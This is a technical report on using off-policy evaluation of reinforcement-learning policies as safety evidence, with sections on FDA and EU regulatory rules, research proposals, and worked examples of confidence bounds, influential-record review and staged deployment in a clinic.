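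The data can come from the manufacturer, a hospital, an insurer or a registry. The FDA recommends obtaining records for individual patients, but will still consider a study if the data holder releases only totals. Most off-policy estimators could not use totals, because they require each patient's condition, treatment and outcome at every step.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers finish the study plan before they see the outcomes. An analyst can estimate clinicians' action probabilities before then, because the estimate requires only patients' conditions and treatments. But a developer who trained a policy on the same records has already used their outcomes, and would need to evaluate the policy on different records.

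### Updates to a device already in use

An off-policy estimate would be easier to defend for an update than for a new device, because the logs could come from an earlier version of the same software. That version can record the exact probability of each recommendation, and the logs would also show how clinicians respond to its advice.

The FDA already lets manufacturers get approval for some updates in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a version from August 2025. Manufacturers do not need to submit a new application for changes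 the plan covers, and the guidance explains which changes still require one.

Suppose the first version of a dosing program chooses with equal probability between two doses that doctors consider equally suitable, and an update would choose the higher dose 80% of the time. The importance weights are 1.6 for the higher dose and 0.4 for the lower one. With these weights, 1,000 logged decisions would have an effective sample size of about 735, enough to estimate the rate of a common side effect quite well. If the first version always chose the lower dose, the logs would contain no information about the higher one.

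Randomising treatment to collect data can create legal requirements. According to the FDA, analysing existing records generally does not require an *investigational device exemption*, the permission needed for many clinical studies of devices. A study may require one if collecting the data influences how doctors treat patients. A manufacturer that randomised doses to produce better logs might therefore need an exemption before it could carry out the off-policy evaluation.

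The FDA has not finalised its broader guidance on AI devices. The January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance. The agency announced in October 2026 that finalising the guidance was one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Rules outside American medicine

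The EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and rules for automated vehicles do not mention off-policy evaluation. The table compares their requirements with those of the FDA and Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

| Rules | Evidence required | Measure of harm | Source of data | Could an off-policy estimate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness | Proposed by the manufacturer, judged by the FDA | Trials or patient records | Possibly, alongside other evidence |
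| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests before release and technical documentation | Developer's metrics, for risks to health, safety and rights | Mostly the developer | Possibly, as one of the tests |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Risk assessments and independent audits | Broad categories of harm set by law | Mostly the platform | Yes, for harms that the logs record |
| Ofcom, recommender systems | Safety measurements during live tests | Users' exposure to illegal content | The platform's own tests | Not as a substitute for those measurements |
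| EU rules, fully automated vehicles | Physical tests, with simulation as a supplement | Safety requirements set by law | Mostly the manufacturer | Mainly by helping to build or check a simulator |

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A confidence bound on a policy's rate of harm could serve as evidence that the policy meets such a threshold. Developers must also describe their test methods and data in the technical documentation, so an assessor could examine how they calculated the bound. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for estimates from logs.

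The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks such as harm to minors, public health and users' well-being, including how their recommender systems contribute to them. Assessing these risks requires a different measure of success from the one platforms usually optimise. Platforms must do the assessment every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. A platform could use an off-policy estimate for this, since it may have millions of logged recommendations with known probabilities. But those logs record clicks and viewing times rather than well-being, so the platform would still need a way to measure harm.

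Some platforms already test changes to their recommender systems on real users. If such a platform has a medium or high risk of at least two specified kinds of illegal content, Ofcom recommends in its codes that it also measure, during these tests, how each change affects users' exposure to that content. An off-policy estimate could help the company drop a dangerous version before the test, but it would not replace these measurements.

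EU rules from 2022 allow manufacturers of automated vehicles to use simulation if they show that it is credible, including by comparing its results with physical tests. The same principle could apply to a simulator learned from driving logs. The manufacturer would need to show that the simulated drivers of other vehicles react realistically to manoeuvres that the logged system rarely made.

### What researchers propose

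Researchers have suggested more specific rules for testing learned policies, but none of these proposals has legal force. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor but cannot inspect how it works. The vendor may have trained it on a reward that leaves out some of the buyer's goals or safety limits, so the buyer uses its own measures to test the policy in new simulated episodes.

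An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds the buyer's safety limit. This prevents a policy from passing by avoiding the task, as a ventilator policy might if it never took anyone off the machine. GS and colleagues then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, a buyer would need 45 episodes without a failure. A bound of 1% would require 230 such episodes, and a bound of 0.1% about 2,300.

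These numbers are easy to reach in a simulator. The method also avoids importance weights, because the buyer runs the new policy directly. GS and colleagues add noise to the policy's observations and actions to find the conditions in which it remains reliable. But the guarantee applies only to the simulated conditions. If the simulator never produces an injury of some kind, the policy could pass thousands of episodes and still cause that injury in real use.

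*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats off-policy evaluation as one stage in a longer process. Before estimating a policy's value, developers would have to document who chose its objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules it must never break. After the estimate, they would test the software at new sites and in *silent deployment*, in which clinicians do not see its recommendations for current patients. Clinicians would then use the software in a limited way before a controlled study.

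Silent deployment protects patients and can reveal technical problems or an unexpected mix of cases. But patients still receive the clinicians' usual treatment, so their outcomes do not show how the new policy would have affected them. Estimating its effects still requires off-policy evaluation, though with newer records.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) makes a similar proposal for online advertising, a less dangerous setting. It uses off-policy estimates to choose which bidding policies to test live before any general use. It relies on a pessimistic estimate instead of the average one, and when the logs cover a policy's actions poorly, it does not allow a direct claim that the policy is ready to launch.

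In drug discovery, safety models reject some candidate drugs early, so nobody learns whether those candidates were dangerous. Researchers can sometimes fill these gaps in the logs, because testing a rejected molecule in a laboratory is usually acceptable, unlike giving a patient a treatment that doctors consider dangerous. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) proposes testing candidates that either the old or the new policy would reject, where feasible, without telling the assessors which policy rejected them. If researchers have to rely on existing records instead, the paper calls for deciding in advance how to identify the policy's effect from those records. It also gives explicit weight to the consequences of passing a seriously harmful candidate.

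### Can records ever be enough?

The case for relying on records is strongest when a trial would be dangerous. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that testing policies on patients in real time is rarely feasible because of the risk. The FDA also accepts that a traditional study may be impractical, for example when assigning patients to a treatment would be unethical. Records can cover more kinds of patients and longer periods than a trial, and analysing them does not expose anyone to the new policy.

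The opposing argument is that a policy's effects depend partly on how people use it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that good results on old records do not show whether clinicians will be overwhelmed by alerts, change their behaviour or carry out recommendations incorrectly. In an intensive-care unit, a safe recommendation could still cause harm if it distracted a nurse from another patient. No estimator can estimate that effect from records made before the software was introduced.

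Records can also produce convincing evidence of a benefit that does not exist. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Under standard practice, fitted Q evaluation indicated that the main policy was slightly better than existing care, with an estimated improvement of 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014). Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome raised the estimate to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value from 0.048 to 0.0002.

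The researchers attribute the apparent improvement to confounding. A common check, the *E-value*, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. It rose from 4.7 to 18.4 with the added reward, which would normally suggest that confounding was an unlikely explanation. Importance sampling could not confirm or refute the result, because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records.

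A regulator who received only the second estimate could easily have mistaken it for strong evidence. Confounding can differ between outcomes, so a developer who adds an outcome to the reward needs to justify that outcome separately.

Estimates from records can still be useful despite these objections. A regulator could block a trial or demand changes because of an unfavorable estimate, but refuse to approve a policy on a favorable estimate alone. This would protect patients from some dangerous policies, although it could also delay a safe one if the estimate were wrong. In the ventilator example, evidence that the new policy greatly increased dangerous hours would be a reason not to try it on patients, even if the exact increase were uncertain.

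Approving a system from records alone is easiest to justify when it makes one decision per patient, the old system chose treatments randomly with known probabilities, and the harm is common and well recorded. The data then resemble a randomised trial that tested the same treatments in different proportions. Most of the medical examples are far from meeting these conditions, because clinicians chose the treatments for reasons that the records only partly contain.

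A small trial can provide better evidence than old records, but it can also harm patients. In the two-treatment clinic, the new policy seriously harms 0.91% of patients. If the clinic tried it on 300 people and none suffered serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate would be about 1%. With 1,000 old records and no harm under treatment B, even the method that bounds each treatment separately gives a limit of just under 3%. But at the true rate, a 300-person trial would seriously harm two or three people on average, about two more than the clinic's existing policy would. With three such cases, the upper limit would be about 2.6%, too high for a regulator who allows no more than 2%.

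The FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposed assessment that combines patient-free benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

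Monitoring measures what happens when the policy is deployed, including how clinicians respond to it. It works well for common harms, which show up quickly enough for a hospital to withdraw the software. For rare harms it can take years. To show with 95% confidence that a policy seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, a hospital would need to observe about 3,000 patients without a single case. At 500 suitable patients a year, that would take six years.

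## How should an estimate be produced and reviewed as safety evidence?

Many of the errors that affect off-policy estimates are easier to prevent than to find afterwards. An assessor and a developer can divide the work like this:

1. The assessor chooses the harm measures, limits, estimator and confidence level before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick them to suit the results.
2. The developer logs the probability of each action and every variable that the harm measures need. Analysts can only estimate missing probabilities, and they can't count harms that nobody recorded.
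3. The old system randomises some actions within safe limits, so that the logs include what the new policy would do.
4. The developer trains the policy on one set of records, and the assessor evaluates it on another.
5. For each harm measure, the analyst reports the estimate, its interval, the number of harmed patients, the largest weights, and the share of the new policy's actions missing from the logs.
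6. Experts check the records that affect the estimate most.
7. If the policy passes, the hospital introduces it in stages and compares the actual harm with the estimate.

### Choosing limits and estimators in advance

A developer who sets a safety limit after the tests could decide whether a robot passes, because changing the limit can reverse the result. In the simulated tests by GS and colleagues, each episode has a safety budget. The upper bound on one walking robot's failure rate under small disturbances averaged 80% with a budget of 25, 38% with a budget of 50 and 3% with a budget of 100.

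The assessor may not know in advance which estimator will work best, but can still fix a rule for choosing one. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) warns that with many candidates, a poor estimator can score best by chance, especially on a small data set. It adapts the rule, used in ordinary prediction, of choosing the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best.

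### Randomising within safe limits

In the two-treatment clinic, giving B to more patients would improve the estimate of harm but also injure more people. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) studies how to design a data-collecting policy that is both safe and efficient. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) requires such a policy to earn at least a set fraction of the existing policy's expected reward, whatever the true reward of each action.

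If rewards can't be negative, a policy meets a 90% requirement by keeping at least 90% of each action's old probability. The clinic could then give B to 19% of patients instead of 10%. Over 1,000 patients, this would cut the standard error of the harm estimate from 0.90 to 0.65 percentage points and cause about 0.8 extra serious harms.

A requirement like this can be very weak for rare harms, so the assessor should limit the harm rate itself. At present 99.81% of the clinic's patients avoid serious harm, and a policy that seriously harmed one patient in ten would still keep 90% of that reward.

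*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) derives the data-collecting policy that gives the least noisy estimate within a safety constraint. It proves that this estimate is unbiased and less noisy than one from running the target policy. The constraint is needed when the reward measures harm. Without it, the least noisy importance-sampling estimate would require giving B to about 97% of the clinic's patients, because B causes nearly all the harm.

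### Keeping evaluation data apart

A policy chosen using a set of records will usually look better on those records than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that each harm 2% of patients, and estimates each harm rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate will be about 1.25% on average. The developer will probably submit the policy with that estimate, but its true harm rate is 2%.

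The same thing can happen when developers tune training settings. Saito and Nomura (2024) found in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* that tuning on an unbiased estimate can select settings whose performance is greatly overestimated.

In the benchmark where Li found this bias, doubly robust estimates were on average 6% to 39% too high in eight settings with known true values. Three data sets from randomised trials showed no such inflation. Li advises against trying to detect the bias in a particular case. If the policy was trained on the outcomes, the assessor should assume the bias is present and use separate data.

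*Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020) reports that one form of data splitting halved the data available for learning and produced worse policies. The assessor can avoid this loss by evaluating the policy on records that the old system produced after training ended. All records from one patient should stay in the same set, because a policy can learn a patient's peculiarities from a single day.

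### One decision, worked through

Suppose the assessor has the clinic's 1,000 records, with one patient seriously harmed under each treatment. The estimated harm rate is 0.91%, with a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. The assessor has to decide whether the policy meets a limit of 2% or 3%.

| How the assessor calculates the upper limit | Result | Under a 2% limit? | Under a 3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
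| Normal approximation, one harm measure | 2.4% | No | Yes |
| Normal approximation, allowing for five harm measures | Just over 3.0% | No | No |
| Exact limit for treatment B's share alone | 4.2% | No | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 11.1% | No | No |

The policy fails a 2% limit by every method. It passes a 3% limit only under the normal approximation, which is unreliable when so few patients suffer harm. Under the exact calculation, B's harm rate could be as high as 4.7%. Since 90% of patients would receive B, B alone could contribute 4.2 percentage points to the policy's overall harm rate.

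An assessor with a 3% limit should therefore conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that the policy is dangerous. If the estimate stayed at 0.91%, about 1,850 records would lower the usual upper confidence limit to 2%. But B would have harmed only about two of those patients, so the normal approximation would still be unreliable.

### Reviewing the records that matter most

In this example almost the whole estimate depends on one patient. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, propose finding such records and showing them to experts. A record's *influence* is the change in the estimate when the analyst removes it, as a share of the estimate:

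influence of record j = | estimate without j − estimate | / | estimate |

The patient harmed under B has an influence of 99%, because the estimate falls from 0.91% to 0.01% without that record. Gottesman and colleagues flag anything above a threshold, such as 5%, and then follow three rules:

- If there are no flagged records, the estimate appears stable, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.
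- If there are some, experts judge whether they show how patients usually respond. If they don't, the analyst can correct or remove them and recalculate, restrict the estimate to patients it doesn't affect, or reject it.
- If a flagged record leads to a state where the logs contain nothing like the new policy's next action, the analyst rejects the estimate without asking experts.

The first test of this method used a simulator of cancer treatment. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With less data, it flagged a sequence that led to a dead end, and the estimate was off by 38%. In another case, it flagged several highly unusual patients, whom an expert could have recognised as outliers, and the estimate was off by 23%.

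The method was then applied to real records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever treatment was most common among the 50 most similar situations, and the reward depended mainly on the next blood-pressure reading. The evaluation data covered 346 stays, and the method flagged six of their 6,863 treatment steps.

One of these steps, which had an influence of 29%, began with a sharp fall in blood pressure that went untreated. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received treatment only at the next step. The doctor attributed this delay to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected the two errors, neither step had a high influence.

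Influence depends on the reward, so an assessor has to repeat the review for each harm measure. Influence also depends on the estimator. In the cancer simulator, three versions of importance sampling gave different lists of the most influential patients.

The method can't easily find harms that someone failed to record. Suppose a clinic patient on B suffered serious harm but the record shows a good outcome. That record has an influence of only 0.1%, but correcting it would double the estimate. Reviewers should also check a random sample of heavily weighted patients with no recorded harm. They should judge whether a record is accurate without knowing how it affects the result, because a real injury is tempting to dismiss as an outlier when removing it would let the policy pass.

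### How a developer could steer the result

A developer can get a more favorable result without falsifying anything. In the clinic, capping the weights at 3 to reduce noise would lower the estimated harm rate from 0.91% to 0.31% and its usual upper limit from 2.4% to 0.8%, so the policy would pass even if the maximum allowed harm rate were 1%.

A developer could also bias the estimate through the choice of data, for example by leaving out a hospital with many injuries because its records are "incomplete", or by starting the evaluation period after a bad month. Trying several analyses, like trying several harm measures, raises the chance that an unsafe policy passes by luck. If such a policy has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent analyses, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one, though the chance is lower when the analyses use the same logs.

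Sometimes a bias like this arises unintentionally. When Li used importance sampling to choose among several policies, the method selected the one that was easiest to evaluate up to 2.8 times as often as that policy was actually the best. Li recommends comparing all candidates on the same logs, because using a different log for each one confuses the quality of the policy with that of its data.

How much of this an outside reviewer can detect depends on what the developer provides.

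| What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The written results | Whether the figures are consistent |
| Logs with both policies' action probabilities | Weights, intervals and influential records |
| The ability to query the new policy | Whether those probabilities are right, and which of its actions the logs lack |
| The original records, before any exclusions | Whether exclusions hid harm, and how the policy does on new harm measures |
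| A list of every analysis and policy tried | How much the intervals must widen to allow for selection |

None of this requires the developer to reveal how the policy works internally. Medical records are confidential, so the reviewer may have to analyse them on the hospital's own computers.

### Testing the policy with fresh runs

With a good simulator, a reviewer can instead count failures in new runs, as in CORE-RL. To test the method, GS and colleagues trained policies in four ways on each of three simulated robot tasks and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. Only two of the 12 policies passed a 5% failure limit, even without added noise. Two of the driving policies always finished the task but exceeded the safety budget in nearly 20% of episodes.

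GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The method uses the exact probability of each number of failures at a given failure rate, so it remains valid when failures are rare. One driving policy failed in 4.60% of episodes but did not pass the 5% threshold, because its upper bound was 5.10%. That bound is adjusted for testing the policy under nine noise settings. For a single setting, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

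A policy whose failure rate is close to the limit needs many more runs. A 5% limit requires 45 runs if none fail, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail.

A simulation result holds only for the simulated conditions, and noise can change it. For one policy that had passed, the failure rate rose from 2.9% of episodes without noise to 68% with 10% noise in both its observations and its actions. An assessor can check the simulator against logs by running the old policy in it and comparing the simulated harm rate with the recorded one. A match is encouraging, but the simulator could still be wrong about actions the old policy rarely took.

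### Training a policy to be easy to evaluate

Developers can also consider evaluation during training. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train policies to maximize

value − β · (average squared error of the value estimate)

where β sets how much accuracy counts. If the estimator is fixed, increasing β can never raise the value of the best policy under this formula, and it may lower it. Suppose policy P has a value of 10 and a squared error of 4, and policy Q has a value of 9 and a squared error of 1. P scores 10 − 4β and Q scores 9 − β, so Q wins once β exceeds one third. The developer gets a more accurate estimate of a worse policy.

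Deshmukh and colleagues reduce this burden by training the estimator alongside the policy. They regularly run a short test of the policy from a few fixed starting points, and a neural network learns from the results to predict the policy's value in other situations. The table compares this method with ordinary training followed by standard off-policy evaluation, using three simulated robots. The first four columns of figures are average errors, and the last is the evaluation-aware policy's total reward relative to the ordinary policy's.

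| Robot | Fitted Q evaluation | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust | Evaluation-aware | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29.2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Reacher | 62.2 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 46.6 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 1.00 |

The estimates were more accurate than the alternatives on two robots and about as accurate as doubly robust estimation on the third, with no real loss of reward. In a navigation task where the short tests left out the obstacles, the method still had the lowest error.

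This is hard to apply to a hospital policy because training took 10 million steps in the environment where the policy would operate, which is possible only in a simulator. The experiments also measured errors only for the reward used in training, so they don't show that a separate harm measure would be easier to estimate. Since the policy and the estimator learn together, an assessor should not treat the developer's estimator as independent evidence.

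### Documenting the evidence

An assessor needs a record of who made each choice and when. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that developers update throughout a system's use. It has six parts, and for the ventilator policy they might contain the following:

| Part | Example for the ventilator policy |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the policy, and since when |
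| Optimization intent | The training reward, and harms such as reintubation that staff monitor separately |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how a clinician can override a recommendation |
| Implementation | How the developer set the penalties and measured each outcome |
| Evaluation | Off-policy estimates, reasons to doubt them, and the required safety limits |
| Maintenance | Dates of future reviews, events that trigger an earlier one, and a log of changes |

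In the optimization section, developers are supposed to list measures that matter for oversight but are not in the reward, and explain why they left them out. An assessor can use that list as a starting set of alternative reward functions. In a sample report for BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues raised questions such as which outputs would make Meta take it offline.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents reward reports as a tool for regulators as well as designers. But developers write these reports and can leave out unfavourable analyses. A report is more useful if the assessor receives a dated copy before the evaluation begins and can compare it with the final version.

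Documentation can also connect an estimate to the rest of the safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) takes an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning and adapts it to systems that use reinforcement learning. An off-policy estimate could support one claim in such an argument, for example that the policy causes fewer reintubations than clinicians do.

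### Introducing the policy in stages

Deployment shows whether the estimate was right, and deploying in stages limits the harm if it was wrong. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that must recommend new items absent from their logs. Its first method trains a policy on half of the logs and uses the other half to check that the policy's value is probably above a safety threshold. In tests based on film ratings, policies trained this way nearly always met the threshold but hardly ever recommended a new film.

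Their second method therefore uses several deployments, starting cautiously and relaxing the safety requirement as earlier deployments build up a margin above the threshold. This may suit film recommendations, but a hospital should not let good results in one stage justify extra injuries in the next. The first method repeatedly checks the second half of the logs during training to decide how cautious to be, so the final policy is not fully independent of those records, and an assessor would want a third set to evaluate it.

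For the clinic, a first stage could treat 100 patients under the new policy and stop if three or more suffer serious harm. If the estimate of 0.91% is right, the chance of stopping unnecessarily is 6%. The chance of stopping is 88% if the true rate is 5%, but only 32% if it is 2%. A first stage this small can therefore detect a badly wrong estimate but will often miss a moderate error.

The first stage would also make the harm estimate more precise. About 90 of the 100 patients would receive B, nearly doubling the number of patients in the records who received it. Pooling the old and new results for each treatment would reduce the standard error from 0.90 to about 0.65 points. The assessor should set the number of stages and the limit for each one before the first patient is treated, because each additional analysis gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass.
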